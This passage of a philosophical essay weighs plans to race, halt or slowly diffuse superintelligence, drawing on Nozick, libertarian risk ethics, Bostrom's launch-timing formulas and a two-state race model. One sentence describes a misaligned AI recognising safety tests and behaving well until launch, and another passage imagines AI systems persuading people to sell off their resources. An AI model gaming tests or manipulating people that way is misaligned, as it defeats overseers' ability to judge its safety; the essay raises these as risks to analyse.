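People alive today also have interests besides survival. Many would like to keep their work, their customs and a world they understand, and they might accept waiting somewhat longer for cures if the upheaval were slower.

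Species partiality, which Matthew Barnett suspects is behind most support for delay, mainly favours human control. Someone who holds it could reject a future run by happy and wise AI systems, and might accept a wait of centuries to avoid one. But it doesn't settle which humans should be in charge. A race that left one government ruling the world with obedient machines would satisfy it. Diffusion might not, if millions of firms gradually handed decisions to AI until people controlled very little.

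### What partiality permits

One defence of partiality appeals to relationships. Most people would think that a mother who fed her baby only after checking that no hungrier baby could use the milk had misunderstood what being a parent means. Another defence is that strict impartiality would leave people with almost no time, money or affection to spend as they chose. There is also an impartial argument for partial behaviour, because children generally do better when particular adults are responsible for them. But that argument permits only as much partiality as works out well for everyone, including children who have no parents.

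These defences fit families better than nations. Still, citizens share laws and taxes, and officials hold their posts on the understanding that they will look after the public that pays them. A health minister who sent the whole budget abroad because foreigners were sicker would break that understanding. The ties within a generation are looser. Partiality toward the species is the most disputed. Defenders can answer the charge that it is arbitrary by pointing out that people share more than a label, since they have similar bodies and childhoods and long common histories. AI systems trained on human culture might come to share some of that history, though probably not the bodies or childhoods.

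Almost everyone who accepts partiality also accepts limits on it. The father at the river may save his daughter first, but he may not push the stranger's child off a raft to make room for her, or let a hundred people drown to spare her a cold. The limit on harming outsiders is stricter than the limit on failing to help them, because it applies even when the harm to them is no bigger than the benefit to the daughter.

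The philosopher Robert Nozick observes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people often apply a similar limit to countries, holding that a principle of non-aggression should govern relations between them. He argues from this that individuals deserve at least as much protection from their own governments.

A race for superintelligence severely tests this limit. An American race plan would expose the roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States to the risk of a misaligned system without giving them a vote. If the plan worked, the winner might be able to easily disable every other country's defences and stop rival AI programmes by threat or by force, as believers in dominance expect, according to Amadori and colleagues. The ordinary case for putting compatriots first justifies a government in spending its taxes on its own laboratories and hospitals, but not in gambling with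 everyone else's lives or disarming peaceful countries.

Racers can reply that they are defending themselves. If a rival is about to build superintelligence and use it to dominate, getting there first may be the only protection. Nozick allows defensive force against someone who poses a threat, even if that person is innocent. But most of the people a race endangers threaten nobody. Nozick leaves open whether a defender may injure "innocent shields", such as people strapped to the front of an aggressor's tanks, to stop an attack. Farmers in Kenya aren't even shields, so a government that endangers them to stop a rival needs a stronger justification than the one it has for fighting the rival.

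Another reply is that the rival would impose the same risk anyway. This excuses only the part of the danger that would exist without the race. Both sides can make this argument, and each side's effort gives the other a reason to hurry. If American racing raised the risk of human extinction from 20% to 25%, the increase would mean nearly 400 million expected deaths outside the United States. Self-defence might justify some of that added risk if the rival's victory would be terrible for most other countries too, but then the argument is no longer mainly about putting Americans first.

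International law offers some support for the outsiders' complaint. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, based largely on the human right to life. That right can also favor using AI. The same paper cites a UNESCO recommendation that encourages states to use AI to improve health and respond to disease. The right to life supports rules on dangerous development more clearly than it supports any particular length of delay.

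The duty not to harm outsiders also limits how countries can enforce a halt. A country that decides not to build superintelligence fails to provide cures it might have provided, but one that uses sanctions or sabotage to stop others from building it is interfering with them and needs a justification. It may have a good one if the project would endanger everyone. Either way, a coalition led by two powerful countries can't treat the consent of the rest as a formality.

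### The libertarian case against a halt

A researcher trains a model on chips she bought with money that investors freely gave her. She has done nothing wrong in the ordinary sense, since she hasn't stolen anything or hurt anyone. Under a halt plan, the government would forbid the work, inspect her computers and eventually imprison her if she carried on. It would do this because of what her work might lead to.

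This is hard to reconcile with Nozick's idea of a legitimate state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, limited to protecting the rights of life, liberty, property and contract. Mack, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia, Individualist Anarchism vs. Minimal State*, recounts the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard's charge that even a minimal state depends on violating rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's attempt to answer such charges fails at every step. Rothbard also thought that nobody may use force against a threat unless it is direct and immediate and someone has begun to carry it out. Training a model in the hope that it will cure cancer doesn't obviously meet that condition.

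Supporters of a halt openly acknowledge that it relies on force. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* proposes a law against further escalation of AI capabilities, with a line drawn "sharply and conservatively" because nobody knows how much further developers can safely go. A conservative line will almost certainly stop some work that would have been harmless. A utilitarian would weigh that loss against the lives the law might save, while a libertarian would say the law wrongs each person whose harmless work it stops.

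Enforcement also gets more intrusive the longer a halt lasts. Inspectors can start with a few large data centres, but Bostrom mentions an extreme case in which a pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern it. A state that tried anyway would have to monitor what ordinary people did on their own computers.

This argument favours diffusion over a halt. It also counts against a race in which the government takes over private laboratories and uses its lead to give orders to the rest of the world. A company that races with its own investors' money is harder to condemn on these grounds, at least until it uses its lead against somebody. Libertarians disagree about whether the company wrongs people before then by endangering them.

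### The libertarian case against imposing the risk

If a company launches a system that has a 20% chance of killing everyone, it endangers eight billion people, almost none of whom have agreed to the risk. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, calls risking other people's property without the means to cover the loss "an indirect form of probabilistic theft". He concludes that letting AI development continue at current levels of knowledge is seriously wrong, even from a very laissez-faire perspective.

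Almost everything people do puts others at some risk, and Nozick admits that risk poses serious problems for anyone who believes in natural rights. If killing someone violates their rights, a natural-rights theory must say how likely death has to be before an action that might cause it violates them too. He considers setting a limit on expected harm, the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny is a violation, so it has no minimum harm from which to set the limit. A limit of a penny's worth of expected harm would forbid driving to work. He finds it hard to imagine any principled place to draw the line.

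Banning every activity that puts others at risk would rule out much of ordinary life. Nozick compares mining and running trains to a compulsory game of Russian roulette with one bullet and a great many chambers. The risk to a passer-by may be the same, but people allow trains and forbid the game because trains are valuable. This explanation seems right, but it lets the value of an activity help decide whether it violates anyone's rights. Someone then has to judge that value, and a society without a central authority may have no way to do so.

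One way to avoid a ban is to let people take risks if they compensate anyone they actually harm. This works tolerably well for car accidents but can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or to collect. The alternative is to compensate everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not the harm occurs. Soares likewise argues that when the danger would kill everybody, developers would have to pay their "premiums" to individuals in advance.

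The payments could be enormous. One commenter on Soares's post took a superforecaster estimate of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 and valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, which gives payments of about $100 billion a year for 77 years. With the 20% risk from the ten-year example, the same method gives a total of four years of world output. The method ignores the value of human life beyond what people produce. Developers might offer a share of the future instead of cash. The commenter imagines a company raising humanity's share of the universe from 90% to 91%, which would look generous but leave everyone in as much danger as before.

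Another problem is that some people won't accept the risk at any price. Another commenter says he would currently accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if he already had $50 million. Since a launch would expose everyone at once, a single such refusal could block it. Nozick permits some actions without consent if the people affected are compensated, because getting everyone's agreement in advance can be impossible or too expensive. That reasoning applies to people who can't be found or reached, but not to people who have heard the offer and refused it.

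Nozick thinks some acts should be illegal even if the person who commits them would pay full compensation. If a man says he may break your arm next month and will give you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month worrying. A system that allowed this would frighten many people who were never hurt or paid. A large risk of extinction could plausibly create that sort of fear. But fear is a weak basis for a right, because it would mean that developers wrong fewer people when fewer people understand the danger.

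Many libertarians worry more about who would set the price. One objector in the discussion of Soares's post points out that charging people for harm they might cause gives lawmakers a lot of discretion, which they could use against activities that should be free. Another says that anyone who wants to restrict a liberty only has to invent a harm, such as divine punishment for homosexuality. Others reply that pollution and contagious disease are real harms, and that courts can tell them apart from imaginary ones. That reply is good for pollution but weaker for AI, because experts disagree so widely about the chance of extinction that a court would have little agreed evidence to rely on.

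The legal philosopher Charles Fried argues that ordinary risks are permissible because people would agree to let others impose them in return for being allowed to impose similar risks themselves. Everyone accepts some danger from other drivers, for example, in exchange for the freedom to drive. This argument doesn't transfer easily to superintelligence, because a few companies would impose the risk and most people would have no comparable risk to impose on them. The bargain would have to rest on shared benefits instead, with some assurance that they would in fact be shared.

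Bostrom argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. This reasonably describes the stakes for people now alive, since they will all die eventually. But a surgeon needs each patient's consent, and may not operate on a whole town while it sleeps even if the operation would help the residents on average. Some residents would want to wait for a safer technique, and an 85-year-old would probably choose differently from a 25-year-old. The 85-year-old could also object to a law halting development, because it would forcibly stop people who would willingly sell him the operation, although he can't demand that anyone develop it for him.

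Nozick's treatment of prohibitions suggests how to sort these complaints. He considers a man with epilepsy who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If other people forbid him to drive for their own safety, they may owe him compensation for the disadvantage, such as the cost of taxis. But a woman who stops a man from playing Russian roulette on her owes him nothing, and neither do neighbours who stop a factory owner from using a very risky but efficient process. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), the same reasoning supports his claim that a dominant protection agency may stop people from enforcing their own rights in dangerous ways, as long as it compensates them.

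A company knowingly launching a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone seems to belong with the factory and the gun. A small laboratory whose work falls on the wrong side of a cautious line is more like the driver. On this reading, a libertarian could support a narrow ban on the most dangerous training runs, with compensation for people it stops unnecessarily. Such a ban is close to a staged plan, but it would amount to a halt if every further advance in the most capable systems carried a large risk. A libertarian who accepts this reading would never support a race, because a race multiplies the risk to people who haven't agreed to it.

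### Why diffusion appeals, and what a decisive weapon would change

Diffusion seems to satisfy both libertarian concerns, at least at first. It spreads power, and it lets people build without permission, trade for AI, and buy protection if they feel threatened. It also leaves room for mistakes, because a bad decision by one company or government doesn't bind everyone.

The appeal of freedom depends on how much damage one person can do. Huemer, a libertarian philosopher, writes that freedom has so far been an almost unmitigated good partly because individual criminals couldn't do very much harm. The worst terrorists have killed thousands of people. But technology tends to get more powerful and cheaper, and a tool that can do a lot of good can usually do a lot of harm. He thinks this eventually leads to a world in which one person could destroy everything, and among eight billion people, somebody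 would want to.

A decisive offensive weapon is one that its user can aim at everyone and that nobody can stop. If eight billion people each had a one-in-a-billion chance of using one in a given year, the world could expect eight attacks a year. If only a thousand people had access, it could expect one attack in a million years. Those figures optimistically assume that access doesn't attract more dangerous people. They still show why such a weapon would turn diffusion from the safest plan for liberty into the most dangerous one, since each new owner would impose a risk of death on everyone else.

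Nielsen (2025) argues that alignment wouldn't remove the fundamental danger, which is the power that superintelligence would give people, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technology. He thinks this matters more than whether a rogue system escapes control, since an AI that faithfully obeyed its owner would also obey one who wanted to commit murder. Nielsen also worries that much alignment work speeds up the development of those capabilities.

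Huemer has little confidence in the usual remedies. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, as they have done with nuclear weapons, but they may not recognise all of them in time. Inventors could develop defences, but he thinks that destroying things is generally cheaper than protecting them. During the Cold War, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would build enough missiles to overwhelm it. The remaining option is to monitor everyone all the time, including government officials.

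He may be too pessimistic about defence. Missiles are only one case, and vaccines, better ventilation and secure software may turn out to be cheap compared with the attacks they prevent. A diffusion plan can work even if defence fails against a few capabilities, as long as someone holds those back. Libertarians can accept that more easily than general surveillance, and those who accept a ban on private nuclear weapons can accept it for the same reason.

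Diffusion could also end human control without weapons. In the discussion of Soares's post, one commenter describes a "rising tide" in which AI systems slowly outperform people at everything, take all the jobs and outbid them for land and resources. If every sale along the way is voluntary, a strict libertarian has no grounds to object. One suggested remedy is to give every living person a share of the universe's resources now, so that people could live on the rent. The first commenter answers that AI systems would talk most people into selling. Partialists who care about their species will probably find the process appalling, and a libertarian who agrees needs some value besides rights to explain why.

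### Rights that resist scoring

Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which forbid each person certain actions rather than setting a total for everyone to minimise. A planner who wants each moral view to score every plan therefore can't score a halt and a launch on his view by counting the rights each would violate. Nozick calls this kind of thinking a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejects it. If a mob is burning down part of a town, someone could perhaps calm it by punishing an innocent man. On his view, this would be wrong even though it would lead to fewer violations overall.

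The same values can therefore rule out different acts for different people, and a count of the violations under each plan leaves out who would commit them. The head of an AI company has to ask whether launching would impose an unacceptable risk on others, because that would be her own act. An official has to ask whether a halt would coerce people who have done nothing wrong. If launching would violate rights, the official may stop it, but that doesn't automatically allow him to search the homes of uninvolved people.

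One technical fix is to give infinite negative weight to one's own violations of rights. Nozick regards this as a gimmick, and it doesn't help a planner much. Any plan that millions of people carry out over a decade has some chance of leading its own officials to violate somebody's rights, so every plan would score minus infinity and the planner couldn't rank them. A more faithful method is to rule out the forbidden plans and choose the best of the rest. But a planner with only 0.3 credence in the libertarian view isn't sure whether to rule them out, and decision rules for moral uncertainty treat such absolute limits in different ways.

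Libertarians could make scoring easier by allowing exceptions to side constraints. Nozick leaves open whether people may violate these constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", and human extinction is surely the clearest candidate. But someone who allows that exception has to decide how likely extinction must be and how much coercion its prevention would justify. A 20% risk might justify inspecting data centres but not reading everyone's messages. Someone who allows no exception has to accept that nobody may search one innocent person's computer, even if that were the only way to save humanity. Huemer had thought there were no very strong arguments against libertarianism until he considered cases like these. He described a future in which only constant monitoring might keep everyone alive, and asked readers for a better alternative because he didn't have one.

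## Models that calculate how long to wait

People who want to maximise something, such as years of life or the chance that humanity survives, can calculate a launch date. A rule against coercion can exclude a plan without determining when to launch. Bostrom calculated launch dates in detail for people alive now. The same method works for the long-run future, and related models cover economic growth and national self-interest.

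### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares how many more years the average living person could expect to live if superintelligence were launched immediately and if it were never launched. Without superintelligence, he puts the figure at 40, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If it is launched, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

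Launching gives the longer life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%.

The result depends heavily on superintelligence defeating ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk of extinction would be 33%. The result also depends on death being the worst possible outcome. Some readers objected that a badly aligned system, or one that served a cruel owner, might keep people alive in misery. A 10% chance of 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for years are good would lower the acceptable risk from 97% to 77%.

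### The best date for people now alive

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom next lets the launch date vary. His model has four inputs. He sets the yearly death rate before launch, m0, at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match the 40 years of remaining life, and the yearly death rate after a successful launch, m1, at 1/1,400. The chance that a launch today would kill everyone is p0, and r is the rate at which safety research shrinks that chance. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, then r = −ln(1 − g), so a 10% yearly reduction makes r about 0.105.

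If the launch comes after t years, the average person's expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) · (1/m1)

The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. E(t) is largest when

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

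If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today.

The formula reduces to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, that level is 18.6%. Starting from 20%, the risk falls that far in about eight months. At that point, another year of research would save about two people in a hundred from a failed launch, but about two in a hundred who would otherwise have lived to see a success would die of ordinary causes.

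Higher starting risks justify longer waits. At the same rate of progress, the best wait is 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50% and 15.9 years if it is 99%. Faster research doesn't always mean a longer or a shorter wait. With a 20% initial risk, the planner should launch at once if research removes 1% of the risk a year, because waiting gains so little. The best wait is 2.6 years if research removes half of it each year, but only about nine months if it removes 99%, because the job is soon done. (One entry in Bostrom's table seems to be a slip. It gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, but his formula gives about 31.)

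In this model, missing the best launch date by a few years reduces life expectancy only slightly. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, a person can expect about 1,121 more years if the launch comes at the ideal time and about 1,094 if it comes after five years, a loss of around 2%. Waiting ten years reduces life expectancy by about 9%. The case for waiting eight months is therefore much less precise than the figure makes it look.

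The constant death rate is a more serious weakness. If 2.5% of people died each year, there would be about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the 63 million that Ritchie and Mathieu give for 2025. The real rate is about 0.77%, because most of the deaths that make up the 40-year average are decades away. In this model, the best launch date depends on the death rate around the time of launch, since that determines how many people would die during one more year of waiting. With 0.77% in place of 2.5%, the best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years, and the planner launches when the risk is about 6%. Today's population will age during the wait, which raises its death rate and shortens the best wait somewhat. If the rate had reached 1% by launch, the best wait would be about nine years.

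This correction is calculated from Bostrom's formula and is not a result he reports. It changes the answer more than most of the refinements in his paper. It also fits the earlier finding that most individuals would gain from waiting even when launching sooner would mean fewer total deaths. The 25-year-old American in that example would want to wait about 25 years if his death rate stayed constant, but it will rise, so he would want to wait somewhat less. The 85-year-old would still want to launch immediately.

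### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom models this with a yearly discount rate of 3%. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, and one of 40 years has a present value of about 18. Because the longer life is now worth less than twice the shorter one, the acceptable risk on the now-or-never test falls from 97% to about 44%. In the timing model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait increases from eight months to 2.6 years.

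Discounting matters most when the risk is high and research is slow. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, it moves the best launch date from today to 29 years from now. For an 80% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, it moves the date to 612 years from now. Nobody alive today is likely to see that launch, so for them the choice is in practice the same as never launching.

A better life after the launch is a reason to launch earlier. If life would be twice as good, the planner with a 20% risk should launch at once, even with 3% discounting. But at this discount rate and rate of progress, a planner facing a risk above 34% should wait even if the future would be infinitely good, because a better chance of reaching it is worth more than reaching it sooner. If the improvement is large enough, discounting starts to favour speed, because an impatient person doesn't want to postpone a much better life.

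Few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom models this caution with a standard economic formula in which each extra year adds slightly less value than the one before. He bases the strength of the effect on studies of how people trade off length of life. With 3% discounting and life twice as good, adding this caution raises the best wait for the 20% case from zero to 1.1 years.

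This is a mild form of caution. Under the same formula, but without discounting or better lives, a person would still accept about a 93% risk of death for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The studies asked people about lifespans they could imagine, so applying their answers to a thousand years is a large extrapolation. Someone who would refuse a 10% risk of death for any number of extra centuries isn't necessarily confused, but this formula can't describe their preferences.

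### Pausing with the finished system

In all the models so far, safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers have the finished system to work on, followed by diminishing returns.

In his illustration, research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 1.3 years would cut the risk nearly in half, so in many cases the best plan is to pause for roughly that long. If the system is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk a year until then, the best pause is about nine months when a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and 1.3 years when it would carry a 50% risk.

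Bostrom then supposes that the planner can also shorten the time before the system exists. When the initial risk is 20% and the system would ordinarily be 20 years away, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch. The planner gives up nearly two decades of ordinary research to reach the productive months of the pause sooner. This reasoning underlies his slogan about moving quickly to harbour and slowly to the berth, and it depends on numbers that nobody has measured. It also assumes that whoever builds the system will be able to stop. If rivals are only a few months behind, a developer that hurried may be unable to pause, and it will have given up the earlier research without getting the benefit of the pause.

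A planner should pause for less time if the world becomes more dangerous once near-human AI exists, for example because the AI helps people make weapons. Medical progress would justify a longer pause. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Critics who say the paper neglects other routes to longer lives are partly right, because Bostrom models medical breakthroughs only as variations and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

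His final model adds safety tests. The planner doesn't know the system's initial risk and considers 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test is equal to the risk at the time. Just before the first test, the planner's average estimate of the risk is 40%. A pass lowers that estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. After each result, the planner decides whether to launch or keep working.

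Testing can shorten or lengthen the wait. In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, it raises the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it cuts the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. This formally supports a staged plan over a fixed date, as long as the people in charge are willing to act on bad results. The model's tests are crude, and it assumes that systems don't game them. A misaligned system that recognised a test and behaved well until launch would pass far more often than its true risk warranted, making the planner unjustifiably more confident.

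### Objections to counting life-years

Bostrom notes that the risk in his models can stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter on the online version of the paper argues that if a 97% chance of universal death is worth accepting for 1,400-year lives, then so is a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives 1,400 years to the other 3%, because average life expectancy is the same in both cases. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the second plan, because the survivors could have descendants. But the second plan is horrible, so the commenter thinks the first must be too.

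Bostrom replied that the now-or-never test shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy under certain assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random group of people might differ morally from letting technology develop, even if the statistics were the same. A lottery would also give people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians would object to.

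The commenter answered that the richer models also lead to launches at high risk. In the basic timing model, a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year leads to a launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. Another 50 years of research would bring it below 3%. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is also a better defense for an official who declines to ban AI than for the company that launches it, since the company itself exposes people to the danger.

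Life-years leave out much of what living people want. Another commenter pointed out that people want the world not to end, and that in the surgery analogy a patient's preferences would decide the matter. Bostrom answered that this wish belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. But existing people have this wish, so it should count on a person-affecting view that takes preferences seriously. Someone who dreaded the end of humanity as much as they valued 1,400 more years of life would accept a risk of at most 49% on the now-or-never test, compared with Bostrom's figure of 97%.

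Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom with much of his own thinking about AI, objects in *Full speed ahead!* both to the calculation and to Bostrom's decision to publish it. He doubts that an average person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live 1,000 years. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Bostrom remarks that his paper covers only one perspective, but Haggstrom thinks this lets him disown its reckless conclusions, while policymakers may take them literally.

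Bostrom had a similar exchange with a commenter. He said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. But he thinks it might be one part of a more complex ethical view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also said that analysts can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. When the commenter predicted that people would quote the paper misleadingly, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

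This seems a good defence of the method, because a planner who gives the person-affecting view some credence needs to know what follows from it, even if they think it is probably wrong. It is a weaker defence of the paper's wording, which presents some conclusions, including the comparison with surgery, as if they held for everyone.

### The best date for the long-run future

Bostrom left the impersonal version of the problem for later work, so the following formula and figures are a new calculation and not his. Suppose that b is the yearly chance that humanity dies out, or permanently loses its future in some other way, while superintelligence doesn't exist. Suppose also that a successful launch ends that danger. A longtermist who wants the best chance of a good long-run future should then maximise

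S(t) = e^(−b·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))

which is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance of a safe launch. The maximum comes at

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(b + r)/b]

This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula, with humanity's risk of extinction in place of a person's risk of death. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait is about 29 years if b is 0.1% and about eight years if b is 1%.

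| Model (20% initial risk, falling 10% a year) | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic model | 8 months | 18.6% |
| Basic model with 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 15.1% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | None | 20% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good, risk aversion | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| Basic model with the 2025 death rate | About 11 years | 6.2% |
| Long-run survival, b = 1% | 8 years | 8.7% |
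| Long-run survival, b = 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |

The long-run figures agree with a 2021 model by Binder, who also weighed the background risk of waiting against the one-time risk of launching. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch in that model is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. After 29 years, the chance of a safe launch is about 99% and growing by 0.1% a year, which is the assumed background risk. In the more dangerous world, the chance after eight years is about 91% and growing by 1% a year.

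Most of the difference between the two moral views in this calculation arises because the yearly death rate is much higher than humanity's yearly risk of extinction. If the two rates were close, longtermists and people with a person-affecting view would want nearly the same date. Choosing a date when they disagree is a problem for theories of moral uncertainty.

Even a tiny background risk limits how long a longtermist should wait. Because research removes a constant fraction of the danger each year, a background risk ten times smaller adds only about 22 years to the wait. The best wait also depends heavily on the speed of research. If research removes only 2% of the danger a year, the best wait is about 72 years for a background risk of 0.1%, but the planner should launch immediately if the background risk is 1%. The background risk, b, should also include any chance that the wait itself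 destroys the future, for example by becoming a permanent ban. With the faster research assumed earlier, a halt with a 1% yearly chance of destroying the future would justify a wait of at most eight years.

The background risk may not be constant either. According to Bostrom, a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could then shorten the dangerous period and improve the long-run odds of survival, even if it temporarily raised the risk. This gives longtermists another reason to hurry, but only if richer societies do spend heavily on protection.

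### When more growth stops being worth the danger

Economists have considered income as well as lifespan. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, explains a model by Jones, published the same year, in which society can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes and then shut it down. While the AI runs, the economy grows unusually fast and humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction. Both the growth and the risk stop when the AI is shut down.

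The best stopping point depends on how much income people would give up for a year of life. Running the AI for another year raises everyone's future income by the growth rate, but it also carries that year's chance of extinction. Continuing is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth fewer years of income than the growth rate divided by the extinction rate. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and a year of life is worth more dollars, so at some point they should stop the AI.

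Suppose that AI brings 8% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that a year of life is initially worth five years of income. Society should then stop running the AI when a year of life is worth eight years of income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, that takes about 37 years, income grows twentyfold, and the total risk of extinction is 31%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, it takes about five years, and the total risk is 5%. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate a finding from Jones's paper, reported by Bostrom, that the best running time is highly sensitive to how quickly extra income loses its value.

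Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces ordinary mortality. Extra income loses value as people get rich, but extra years of life, which are also what people put at risk, lose value much more slowly. A technology that doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years would justify a risk of up to 50% for anyone who cared only about expected years. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that longer life is the strongest reason for people now alive to accept danger, and that higher income is a weak reason for people who are already comfortable. Houlden's extensions allow some growth without AI and let a pause or investment make the technology safer.

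### Two states that can race or pause

A single planner who controls the date can ignore what rivals would do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models two self-interested states, each of which can race towards superintelligence or join a moratorium. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its contributors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which published the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

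A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and a smaller payoff if its rival wins safely, or zero if the winner takes everything. If control is lost, both states get −C, where C is the harm of the disaster relative to the benefit of victory. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, while a state that pauses has none. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses. The 15% figure is a reasonable guess, between the median extinction risk of around 5% in some surveys and the higher chances of very bad outcomes in others.

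Four situations, which the paper calls strategic worlds, can result. In Preemption, each state races whatever the other does. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears disaster and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

The formulas in the paper's appendix can be used to calculate the boundaries. If two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about how capability turns into victory (0.1 on the paper's scale), the states race when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a moratorium is stable if each state trusts the other. Above 8.9, each would pause even if its rival raced.

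| Evenly matched states | C at which a mutual pause becomes stable | C at which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, uncertainty 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Uncertainty 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner (0.7 instead of 1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 5% risk from racing instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

A purely self-interested state can thus want a moratorium, depending on how bad it thinks defeat would be. A government that thinks being ruled by its rival would be almost as bad as extinction has a C close to zero, and it will race. One that could tolerate defeat, but not the death of all its citizens, may have a C well above nine.

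Agreement is harder when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states took the same precautions. If C is above about 1.4, the leader should pause whatever its rival does. But the laggard will race unless C is above about 3.6, because it has little to lose by gambling. The laggard therefore needs more convincing. If the United States leads, an American halt would have to include an offer to China, and vice versa if China leads.

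Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters by researchers, polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the network of national safety institutes that followed. These show growing concern, but a government gives up little by signing a declaration. Roussel and colleagues concede that the scope for a moratorium currently looks limited.

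The model also leaves out options that most real governments would consider. States can stop but not slow down, so staged plans are impossible, and the model assumes that pausing is perfectly safe. Each state chooses only once, although in reality each could watch the other and respond. According to the paper, more competitors would probably make a moratorium harder to sustain. The model also treats each state as a single rational actor, although its leaders may care more about the next election than about the national interest.

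### What the formulas leave out

All of these models need figures for the present danger and for how fast research reduces it, and nobody has measured either. Assuming that research removes a steady fraction of the risk is convenient, but alignment might depend on a few breakthroughs that come soon, late or never. A planner who thinks the rate might be 2% or 50% can't just put the average into the formula, because the best wait doesn't change steadily with the rate. It makes more sense to revise the date as research progresses, which none of the fixed-date models allow.

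The single-planner models also assume that nobody else will launch first. If each year brought a 5% chance that a less careful project would launch a system with a 50% risk of catastrophe, the best wait for the longtermist with a background risk of 0.1% would fall from 29 years to under two. A longtermist might therefore support a halt of decades if it binds everyone, but a pause of only months if one careful company is pausing alone.

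The formulas also can't represent much of what partialists and libertarians care about. Bostrom's equations measure years of life, and the long-run formula measures the chance of survival. A launch that brought excellent medicine but left one government ruling everyone else would count as a complete success under both.

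## Weighing moral theories by expected choiceworthiness

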